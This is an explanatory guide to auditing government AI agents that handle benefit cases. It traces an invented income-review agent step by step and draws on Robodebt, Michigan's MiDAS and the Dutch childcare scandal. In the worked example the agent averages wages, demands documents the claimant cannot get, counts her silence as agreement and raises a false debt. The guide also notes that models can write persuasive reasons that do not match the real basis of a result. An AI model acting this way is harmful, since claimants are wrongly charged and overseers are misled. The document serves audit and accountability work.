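# How to audit government AI agents that handle citizens' cases in many steps

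## Government AI agents and the steps of a case

A government AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over several steps using tools such as databases, calculators and letters. Governments have begun to try such agents in casework, which means working out what a particular person may receive or owes. A case is everything an agency does about one person's claim, review or debt, from opening to final outcome. Auditors check how an agent handles cases, so they first need to know what steps a case involves.

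### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that acts on its output. The program gives the model a written goal, the agency's instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and passes the record back to the model, which produces its next output. This repeats until the model's output closes the task or the program stops the loop, for example where the agency requires human approval.

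A step is any recorded action in a case, such as a search, a calculation, a message or a human approval. The trajectory is the full ordered record of the steps, including what the agent saw and did at each one. Nobody fixes the whole sequence beforehand, so two cases with the same facts can follow different trajectories. Each result also becomes evidence for the next step, so the agent can later treat a wrong figure from early in the case as an established fact.

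Older government systems lack this loop. Suppose an agency wants to find people who received too much benefit because they earned more than they declared. A fixed-rule program applies a test that programmers wrote in advance to every file. A statistical model gives each claim a risk score so that staff can open the highest-scoring ones first; the UK has tested a model that selects benefit claims for review. A chatbot answers claimants' questions about the income rules. None of these systems opens a case, requests a document and then works out what to do about the reply.

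*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI systems into five types. It puts two systems in different types only where the technical difference changes what somebody can do, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic.

| Type | What sets it apart | Example | How an auditor can check it |
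|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write the decision rules | Benefit eligibility systems in Florida, Texas and California | Read the rules, then see what they do to real data |
| Glass-box | The rules come from past data, and experts can read them | Allegheny County's score for the risk of child abuse or neglect | Inspect the weight on each variable |
| Black-box | The rules come from past data, and even experts cannot read them | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener | Test its behaviour from outside |
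| General-purpose | Someone, often an outside company, trains the model for general use and the agency adapts it | New York City's MyCity chatbot | Test it on the agency's own task |
| Agentic | The system pursues goals and acts on its surroundings over time | Estonia's Bürokratt, still at an early stage | Examine the whole process and monitor it as it runs |

Agentic systems are a subset of general-purpose systems, which are a subset of black-box systems. An agent therefore has the unreadable logic of a black-box system and a general-purpose system's dependence on outside suppliers, and it can also act. The MyCity chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, but that advice did damage only if an employer followed it. An agent that gets the rules wrong may already have sent a letter by the time anyone notices the mistake.

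Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this shifts oversight from the single decision to the process, and from evaluation afterwards to monitoring during the run. In benefit cases the auditor needs to monitor the process and also evaluate the decision afterwards, because a person with a debt wants to know whether the debt is right, however orderly the process was. The typology also gives reason to read the research literature with caution, since a finding about "AI in government" may well come from a study of risk scores. In a sample of 91 prominent papers on AI in government, 31% were motivated by a different type of system than the one they studied, and 41% drew conclusions broader than that system could support.

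Real systems mix the types. An agent often hands its arithmetic to a hand-coded calculator, which can work perfectly on the wrong number.

### One case in eight steps

The income-review agent is an invented example. It reviews 100,000 benefit cases a year to find people who earned more than they declared. The benefit pays $600 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $200 a fortnight without reducing the payment, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. By law, earnings count in the fortnight the person earned them.

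Elena Ruiz, also invented, worked in a café from July to December and earned $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The café closed and she went on to the benefit in January. From then until the end of June, another 13 fortnights, she had no earnings and declared none, so she owes the agency nothing.

1. Open the case. The agent sees a tax office figure of $13,000 for the year and declarations that add up to zero. It opens a review. The two figures cover different periods, twelve months and six, and an agent that overlooks this will open cases on differences that need no explaining.

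2. Match the person to tax and employer records. The agency's rules require a match on the tax number. The agent finds an employer's entry with the right name and date of birth and accepts it without checking the number. It happens to have the right Elena Ruiz. With a more common name it could have picked up a stranger's wages.

3. Retrieve earnings. The employer's record holds an annual total and, in a separate field, the date on which the job ended. The agent requests only the total. A different slip at this point would be to count the same wages twice because the café appears under both its trading name and its legal name.

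4. Assign earnings to fortnights. The agent has one annual figure and needs 26 fortnightly ones, so it divides $13,000 by 26 and enters $500 in each, including the 13 fortnights in which Ruiz had no job. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts from the same kind of averaging.

5. Compare the earnings with what Ruiz declared. The agent sends its figures to a calculator. Earnings of $500 are $300 over the free amount, which takes $150 off each payment, and over 13 fortnights that comes to $1,950. The calculation is correct and the answer is wrong. Here the agent could also compare the wrong dates, or overlook a declaration that Ruiz had amended.

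6. Write to Ruiz and wait for a reply. The agent sees an apparent overpayment and drafts a letter asking for payslips for all 26 fortnights within 14 days. It sends the letter in English, although a note on the file records that Ruiz asked for Spanish. She cannot produce payslips for months without work, nobody answers the phone at the café, and the deadline passes.

7. Decide whether there was an overpayment. The agent sees a calculated sum and no reply. It treats the silence as agreement and proposes a debt of $1,950, with a short written reason. An official reads the summary and approves it. The written reason carries a risk of its own, since language models can produce persuasive explanations that do not match the real basis of a result.

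8. Start recovery. The agent sees an approved debt and takes $65 a fortnight from Ruiz's benefit, which will go on for 30 fortnights. It could also begin before her time to appeal has run out, or skip a check for hardship.

A working agent's record would contain more steps than this, because matching one person to an employer might take several searches, each a separate step.

### Errors, harm and bias

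An outcome error is a final result that is wrong in law or in fact. Ruiz's debt of $1,950 is one.

A process error is a step that breaks a rule or misuses evidence, whether or not the final result is right. The agent made one when it matched Ruiz by name and date of birth, though this had no effect in her case. It made another when it averaged her wages, which produced the debt. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned $500 every fortnight. Auditors who check only outcomes will pass an agent that was right by luck. If they check only process, they can fill a report with harmless breaches and miss a debt based on a wrong record that the agent handled according to the rules.

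Harm is what the person loses. Ruiz loses $65 a fortnight and perhaps falls behind on the rent. A person can be harmed even without an outcome error. If Ruiz had spent two weeks hunting for payslips before the agency dropped the matter, the outcome would have been right, but she would still have lost that time.

An agent is biased if it systematically treats groups differently, or gets one group's cases wrong more often than another's, and the facts of the cases do not justify the difference. The English letter would be an example of bias if the agent regularly ignores language requests, because Spanish speakers would then reply less often and the agent counts silence against them. Ruiz's file can raise this suspicion, but auditors need to compare it with other people's cases to confirm it or rule it out.

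### Agents that advise, prepare or decide

An agent advises when it gives information or a recommendation and leaves the action to someone else. It prepares when it gathers evidence and drafts a decision for an official to make. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone's approval.

One agent can do all of these in a single case. Formally, the income-review agent only prepares, since an official signs at step 7. But nobody approved its decisions to open the case, fetch the annual total without the end date, or ask for payslips. The official who signs sees a summary with a $1,950 discrepancy and a claimant who did not answer, but no sign that the agent never retrieved the end date. To catch the mistake, the official would have to go back to the employer's record, which is the work the agent was meant to spare officials.

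The agent's choice of which document to request matters most, because it determines what evidence can exist by the time anyone signs. Ruiz could have ended the case with one line if the agent had asked when she stopped working at the café, but it asked for papers she could not get. Researchers use the term administrative burden for the difficulties people face in dealing with government, such as learning complicated rules or finding out whether they qualify. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) applies the idea to the agents that citizens use to write claims and complaints. It collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of services facing a surge of such submissions. A government's quickest defence is to add friction, such as a fee, but Schmitz, Hammond and Chan warn that friction often makes access less equal. An agent's needless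 request for 26 payslips also adds friction, but no minister or manager chose to add it.

Human caseworkers also ask for the wrong papers, but a caseworker who keeps making this mistake affects only their own files, while an agent can repeat it in all 100,000 files.

### What governments run now

The largest plan is in the United Arab Emirates, whose Cabinet announced in April 2026 that it would move half of government sectors and services to agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official text, describes "autonomous execution and decision-making" and a phased rollout under a dedicated taskforce. It does not list the services or define when one counts as moved to agents. Under the plan, the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt agents, which gives them a reason to use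 a loose definition. About a month later The National reported that agents were working in tax auditing, technical support and procurement. Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, told the newspaper that it processes two million decisions a day within the government. This figure comes from a supplier, and a "decision" could be anything from sorting a document to closing a tax audit.

The UK's agent is a pilot. Anthropic is helping the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with job seekers. The company says the system gives career advice, remembers earlier conversations and routes people to the right service, but mentions no power over claims. The assistant goes further than GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that draws only on published guidance and has no access to personal records. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026),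 from the chatbot's builders at the Government Digital Service, reports 90% accuracy. That score measures answers to questions, not how well an agent would handle a case.

Ukraine has an agent in live use, but it is still in open beta. Diia is the state's app and portal for public services, and its assistant, Diia.AI, was already issuing income certificates on the portal when the mobile version was announced in May. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) that the app version would issue residency certificates and notify people of traffic fines, with a payment link. The ministry counted 3 million users of the mobile agent in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). User numbers are weak evidence of completed tasks, though. For the portal, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI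 agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reported more than 200,000 users by March and just over 6,000 certificates, about three for every hundred users. Issuing certificates and sending notices of fines are also short tasks that don't involve weighing conflicting evidence. The ministry plans to have Diia use data in state registers to suggest payments that people are entitled to. It aims to launch the first such service by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026).

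The Kansas Department of Labor appears to come closest to the income-review agent because software reportedly settles some of its unemployment claims, but it is unclear whether that software uses AI. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes this "auto-adjudication" as part of a move to agentic AI that gives staff more time for cases that need judgment. StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) lists the department's AI as chatbots, transcription and help with writing software, and does not mention adjudication. Fixed rules can settle simple unemployment claims, and neither article identifies what does so in Kansas. Until the department does, it is safest to describe these as automated decisions of an unknown type.

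None of these accounts documents an agent that carries a disputed claim from opening to decision, with its steps, its error rate and the point at which a person takes over. Such agents may well exist, since press statements are an unreliable guide to the systems agencies use internally. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) relays the US agency's own claims for fiscal 2026, which include call routing and voice recognition that handle 40% of calls to its national number. Robles (2026) reports in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* that the agency can also obtain a disability claimant's medical records within seconds or minutes. This speeds up the equivalent of step 3, but computers can exchange these records without an agent.

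Other agencies use AI in the processing itself. Worcestershire County Council in England has used it to support work on 2,500 bus pass applications so far, according to *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* (Lepone, 2026). At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) also reports a complaint from Representative Nikki Budzinski that, according to some employees, the department's claims technologies produce incorrect information. An auditor can use such a complaint as a starting point, but has to check a sample of cases to estimate an error rate.

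## What Robodebt and similar failures show about chains of decisions

Governments automated parts of benefit casework long before they had AI agents, sometimes with disastrous results. Three cases have a good public record: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the Dutch tax office's treatment of parents who received childcare benefit. They are useful to auditors because inquiries and reviews have traced many of the wrong outcomes to the steps that produced them.

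### Robodebt step by step

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared tax records with the income people on benefits had declared and sent debt notices to those who seemed to have declared too little. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how this came about. The steps below draw mainly on the commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

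Human Services had matched its records with the tax office's for years before that. The matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, according to Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department still matched the records but stopped doing most of this investigation.

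1. Data match. The department's software compared each person's annual earnings in tax office data with the total the person had declared. It seldom picked the wrong person: the Ombudsman's report puts mismatched identities at around 20 a year. The weak point was the assumption that a discrepancy probably meant an overpayment, in any year back to 2010–11. The safeguard that went was selection. Human Services planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from the first three financial years alone, including all the low-risk ones that officers had never had time for.

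2. Discrepancy letter. Software sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address and allowed 21 days for a reply. The department assumed that letters would arrive and that people could document wages from as long as five years before, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Previously an officer would have got in touch to see whether there was a simple explanation. Now the letter did not even give the compliance team's phone number. Staff had left it out on purpose, to make people respond online.

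3. Online response. At this point the person had to act. The letter asked people to "confirm" their income, and many saw a correct annual total and confirmed it. The department took this as permission to spread the total over the fortnights. A casual security guard, Mr S in the Ombudsman's report, got a debt of $3,777.43 this way, which the department later cut to zero. The lost safeguard was the department's use of its power to question employers. By her own account, Ms H asked staff to contact her former employer and they told her that this was her responsibility. Her debt of $5,874.53 also fell to zero.

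4. Income averaging. If the person confirmed the total, did not reply or left gaps, software divided the tax office figure evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported. This assumed level earnings throughout, and employers did not have to give dates more exact than the financial year. Under the department's older guidelines, officers could average only after trying every possible means of getting the real figures. The same guidelines warned that the result would be wrong for someone who had worked only part of the year. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

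5. Debt notice. Software calculated the debt, issued the notice and added a 10% recovery fee if the person had not been in touch. The law allowed this fee only where someone had withheld or misstated information without a reasonable excuse, so the department was assuming that people who said nothing had no excuse. No officer considered whether they might have one. The notice did not explain the calculation either, which left people with little to check.

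6. Recovery. Human Services took money from current benefits and tax refunds and passed unpaid debts to collectors. It assumed that people knew about their debts. Ms G's notice went to an online account that she had set up only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the department referred her to collectors while she had a sick newborn in hospital. Once she supplied payslips, her debt fell from $2,914.20 to $610.07. In the old process, recovery had followed an officer's finding. Now it could follow a calculation that nobody had verified.

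In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement with the victims, gives the newest official totals. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It later promised to refund that money.

All of these debts were outcome errors because they had no legal basis. It is much less clear how many were also for the wrong amount. Mr S owed nothing, while Ms G did owe something. The Ombudsman asked Human Services how many debts averaging was likely to overstate and how many it was likely to understate, and Human Services replied that it had not modelled this.

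### The averaging error in numbers

Suppose a person earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then has no work for 13 fortnights, claims benefit and correctly declares zero. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rule. (Elena Ruiz had the same work history, but her invented benefit let her earn $200 before it fell, so her false debt was smaller, at $1,950.)

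| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $500 | $500 | $13,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit paid | $0 | $0 |
| Cut after averaging | No benefit paid | $175 | $2,275 |

The $500 is $350 above the free amount, and half of that is $175. Over 13 fortnights, the $175 adds up to a false debt of $2,275, which the 10% fee would raise to $2,502.50.

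The software's arithmetic is correct with or without the date the job ended, but the whole debt arises because that date is missing. Had the employer reported it, the software would have averaged the $13,000 over the first 13 fortnights only, giving $1,000 in each of them, nothing in the fortnights on benefit, and no debt.

The size of the false debt depends on how a person divides the year between work and benefit. At the same wage, someone who works for only three fortnights has averaged earnings of about $115 a fortnight, which is under the free amount, so they have no false debt. Someone who works all year never claims, so they have none either. The false debt is largest, at about $2,350, for a person who works 15 fortnights and claims for 11. Averaging therefore did most harm to people who moved in and out of work, who are among those the benefit exists for. Peter Whiteford, who wrote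 an expert report for the Royal Commission, made a similar point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He singled out students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

Averaging can also favour the claimant. A person who stays on benefit all year, earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and declares none of it is overpaid $425 in each of those fortnights, or $5,525 in total. Averaging gives $175 in each of 26 fortnights, or $4,550, because it applies the free amount even in fortnights when the person earned nothing. Across a large caseload, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so an auditor who checks only the total owed could find it about right while most of the individual debts are wrong.

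### The warnings about averaging

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law that based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared.

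A pilot in 2015 gave another warning. Only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures. Counting the people who never got in touch, about 80% of cases relied on those figures, close to the 76% that the department later recorded for averaged debts. The pilot's evaluation also noted that appeals were below the normal rate, at about 2%. This was weak evidence of accuracy, because reviewers had decided only eight appeals by then and had changed the result in seven.

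In September 2016 the department released the system in full and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By December newspapers were running many reports of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the minister about averaging.

The Ombudsman's investigation should matter most to an auditor, because it was an independent check and it cleared the scheme. Its April 2017 report concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services) at the time of the decision. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the system could calculate a debt correctly if the person entered the right earnings for each fortnight. That was true, but most debts were calculated from averaged earnings. A footnote in the report lists five complainants whose debts fell from a total of $16,211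 to $1,210 on reassessment. People who complain are not a representative sample, but a drop of more than 90% was reason to check one, and the Ombudsman did suggest that the department test a sizeable sample of debts.

Glenn also relied on officials for information about whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman's office new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When investigators pressed for the 2014 advice, officials provided it, along with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Afterwards ministers and departments cited the Ombudsman's report to anyone who questioned whether the scheme was lawful.

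Meanwhile the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, was setting debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging in the rest. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them. In August 2018 outside solicitors reached the same conclusion as the tribunal in a draft advice, which nobody finalised or acted on. The practice ended only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised, in September 2019, that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence.

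*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guide from Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, lists four names for the scheme between 2015 and 2019. An auditor who scoped the work by project name could have mistaken one scheme for four separate ones.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, the same kind of arithmetic led to accusations of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had cheated. Bridge Michigan reported that the system was designed without human oversight. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) counts roughly 50,000 cases, involving about 40,000 people, from October 2013 to August 2015.

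The most common faulty chain began with the wages an employer had reported for a quarter. The agency averaged them over the whole quarter, so the person appeared to have worked in weeks for which they had claimed benefits and reported no wages. It treated this as evidence of fraud and added a penalty. For example, if a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, averaging turns the $6,500 total into $500 in each of 13 weeks, and the worker appears to have hidden eight weeks of wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

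The computer alone made the finding in more than 20,000 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of its automated findings and judged 93% of them wrong, and the Associated Press (2017) also reported that rate for determinations made by the computer. The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%.

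The figures show that a finding handled by staff can still have little better than an even chance of surviving review. The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but the figures cannot establish that this involvement caused the difference, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in this second group, or about 4,950 cases. That was a third of all the cases the agency had reviewed in the group. Another 22.5% were reversed because of information that the agency obtained or considered only after its decision. In a further 5% there had been no overpayment, which by definition rules out fraud.

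A reversal does not always mean that the person was innocent. When a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer could supply a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not cooperate. Some people may therefore have won because the agency could no longer prove its case. That is the right result, because whoever alleges fraud must prove it. But it means that 47.5% is the share of findings the agency could not support, which may be higher than the share of people who had done nothing wrong.

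Michigan's Auditor General also examined MiDAS, separately from the review that produced the 93% figure. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the Auditor General called on the agency to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud. The explanation matters because the claimant is often the only person who knows which weeks they worked. A claimant who doesn't know that the accusation rests on an averaged quarter will not think to mention those weeks.

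### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office often drew a wrong conclusion from a correct fact, such as a real mistake on a form. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the childcare costs, according to NL Times (2020). It also regarded dual nationality as grounds for suspicion. It then stopped the benefit without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the first inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could be enough to start a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reported.

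The tax office's all-or-nothing approach to repayment then multiplied the damage. Suppose a family receives €12,000 in childcare benefit and pays €200 less than its own share. An official who checks the file will correctly confirm the mistake, but if the tax office reclaims the whole €12,000, the debt is 60 times the shortfall. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Some had to repay everything they had ever received because of very small mistakes.

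Later steps could increase a debt further. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, which exceeded one partner's earnings. They fell behind, penalties raised the demand from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The two Dutch News articles give very different estimates of how many children the authorities removed from affected families, more than 1,600 in one and 3,104 in the other. Neither estimate establishes how many of the removals happened because of the debts.

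The Dutch parliament set up a second inquiry because the first had revealed what happened but not how it could have happened, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The House's report on the second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed institutions across the state. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report* (2024), it found that cabinet and parliament had failed people, the tax authority had acted unlawfully and the courts had offered no protection.

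### Early errors and late consequences

In all three countries the mistake was easy to correct at the step where it entered and hard to correct by the time anyone noticed it. Asking when the job ended would have resolved many Robodebt cases at the second step. After recovery began, the same correction required payslips, phone calls, a reassessment and sometimes a tribunal hearing. The steps in between often worked as their designers intended, so a check on any one of them could find nothing wrong.

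Australia deliberately moved the burden of proof to the citizen. Glenn's list of the scheme's main efficiencies began with Human Services no longer using its powers to get information from employers, which the person with the debt did not have. Michigan's review suggests how hard it was to get this information without them, since employers there often failed to provide weekly wage figures even when a state agency asked.

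People who did not answer a Robodebt letter might have moved house, gone abroad, stopped checking an online account or decided that an old benefit claim could no longer concern them. Human Services treated all of them as if they had accepted the tax office's figures, so a letter that never arrived could lead to a debt. The Dutch parents could object, but they had little to argue against because they were not given reasons for the decision.

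People who saw that something was wrong could usually correct only the case in front of them. A tribunal member could set aside one debt, and a compliance officer could recalculate one from payslips. Human Services treated each correction as new information about one person, although it was also evidence about the department's method. Ministers and senior officials had the authority to stop income averaging, but some had reason not to want that evidence because the government was counting on the savings.

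### How AI agents differ

Robodebt applied the same averaging rule to every case, so a lawyer could find the conflict with the statute by reading the rule, without examining any cases. Lawyers at Social Services did this before the scheme sent its first letter. An agent may have no such rule to read. Nobody told the income-review agent to average Elena Ruiz's wages, and it might do this in every such case or in one out of ten. An auditor would have to examine a sample of cases to find out.

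This flexibility could also prevent errors. Robodebt's software could not take into account that a person who claimed benefit in January had probably just lost a job. An agent could notice this in the file, ask when the job ended and close the review. But it could also misread a payslip or overlook a reply. If it makes such mistakes irregularly, they will be harder to find than a bad rule that affects everyone in the same position.

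Much of the damage came from human decisions that better software would not have changed. Australian officials went ahead with income averaging despite legal advice and left it out of the Cabinet proposal. The Dutch tax office used risk scores to select applications, but the scores did not require anyone to reclaim a family's entire benefit over a small mistake. An AI agent instructed to carry out the same policies would have produced the same debts. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of how often AI agents make mistakes, but much better evidence of what a government agency may do once a mistake has been made.

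The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that government publish the business rules and algorithms behind its automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems. Publication would probably have exposed Robodebt's error, because income averaging was part of the rules. An AI agent could average incomes even if its published instructions forbade it, so independent experts would also need records of what the agent did in individual cases.

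## Setting the scope: what impact assessments cover and what they leave out

An impact assessment is a structured review, usually before launch, of what an automated system could do to the people it affects. Many governments require one before an agency uses AI on people's cases, so it is often the first document an auditor receives, and it shows what the agency thought it was building. But if it covers only the final decision about a debt, auditors who keep to its scope would have no reason to check how Elena Ruiz's wages were assigned to months when she had no job.

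### Four government instruments

Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. The US Office of Management and Budget set rules for "high-impact" AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes an AI impact assessment tool for federal agencies.

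| Instrument | Unit | When an agency must do it | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | At the start of design and again before launch | A scheduled review, or a change in what the system does or covers |
| EU | A public body's use of a high-risk system | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | The agency considers that part of the assessment is out of date |
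| United States | A high-impact use of AI | Before deployment | A reassessment schedule that the agency sets |
| Australia | An AI use case | From the design stage, before deployment | A significant change in scope, function or context |

The EU duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, postponed it for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include granting and reclaiming public benefits. Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one published standard so far, on quality management.

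Agencies that launch a system early have even longer to comply. Under the amended text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules apply to a system already in service only if its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An income-review agent launched in November 2027 could handle more than 250,000 cases before its agency had to assess it.

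artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* places the duty on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services. They must describe the processes in which they will use the system, the people it is likely to affect, the risks to those people, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The European Commission's *Article 27* adds that an agency may rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases", so auditors should check how similar the cases are. An assessment of software that picks files for review would not cover an agent that also writes to claimants and counts a failure to reply against them.

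The AI Act also exempts some Annex III systems that only do preparatory work. An agency might claim this exemption for the income-review agent because an official signs at step 7. The claim would probably fail, because the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and EU law counts the automated evaluation of a person's economic situation as profiling.

The US memorandum defines a use of AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The word "actions" helps an auditor, because taking $65 a fortnight from Ruiz is plainly an action. "Principal basis" is easier to dispute, since an agency could argue that the employer's record was the basis for her debt and that the agent's choice of which field to request was a detail. But the memorandum also requires testing before deployment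 and ongoing monitoring afterwards, so a narrow impact assessment need not be the only check.

Australia's tool starts with a shorter risk assessment, and a low-risk use case does not need the full version. Whether an agency has to complete the full version therefore depends largely on how it describes the use case. "Reviewing people's income and raising debts" is unlikely to pass as low-risk, but "matching records", "drafting letters" and "calculating differences" might if the agency assessed each one separately.

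### How Canada scores a system

Canada's tool is the most detailed of the four, and auditors can check its arithmetic. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 of those points and questions about impact for up to 52. The remaining points are for questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and measures to reduce the risks.

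The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) anything above that. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points subtracts 15% from its risk score before determining its level.

Suppose a system scores 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, the system's risk score falls to 76.5. That is 45% of the maximum, which moves the system down to Level II.

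The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, including how much human involvement the process needs. Under an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the policy that makes the assessment compulsory, Level I and II systems could decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, a person had to make the final decision, and the process also needed specific points where people could intervene. Auditors should therefore verify the mitigation answers as carefully as the risk answers. At the design stage, many mitigation answers are promises, given in response to questions that begin "Will you". Departments must complete the form again before launch to confirm that the answers match the system they built.

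Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, the rule makes a system look safer the less its owners know about it. For example, an agency may well not know in advance how often an agent will ask for documents that people cannot get.

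### The income-review agent on Canada's form

The questions in the table paraphrase GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a document on a collaboration site for Canadian public servants. The middle column has answers an agency could give in good faith if it thought the debt decision at step 7 was the only one.

| Question | Answer for step 7 alone | Answer for the whole case |
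|---|---|---|
| Is the automation full or partial? | Partial, because an official signs | Partial at step 7, but the agent opens cases and demands documents without approval |
| Does the system exercise judgment or discretion? | No, it compares a sum with a limit | Yes, it chooses what evidence to request and how to treat silence |
| Does it do anything that no human does now? | No, officials already decide on debts | Yes, if it reviews small discrepancies that staff never had time for |
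| Can the agency reverse the impact? | Yes, it can cancel the debt and refund the money | Only partly, because a refund does not undo missed rent or lost time |
| What proportion of clients does the system apply to? | Those with a proposed debt | Everyone whose records it compares |
| Does it analyse unstructured data, such as text and images? | No, it has a calculated sum and a missing reply | Yes, it reads payslips, letters and notes on file |
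| Does it use all the information the client provided? | Not applicable, because Ruiz did not reply | No, it sent an English letter although she had asked for Spanish |

If the agency described the agent's connections honestly, the answers about data sources would be the same in both columns, because the agent uses personal information from several sources and exchanges data with other IT systems regardless of what counts as the decision.

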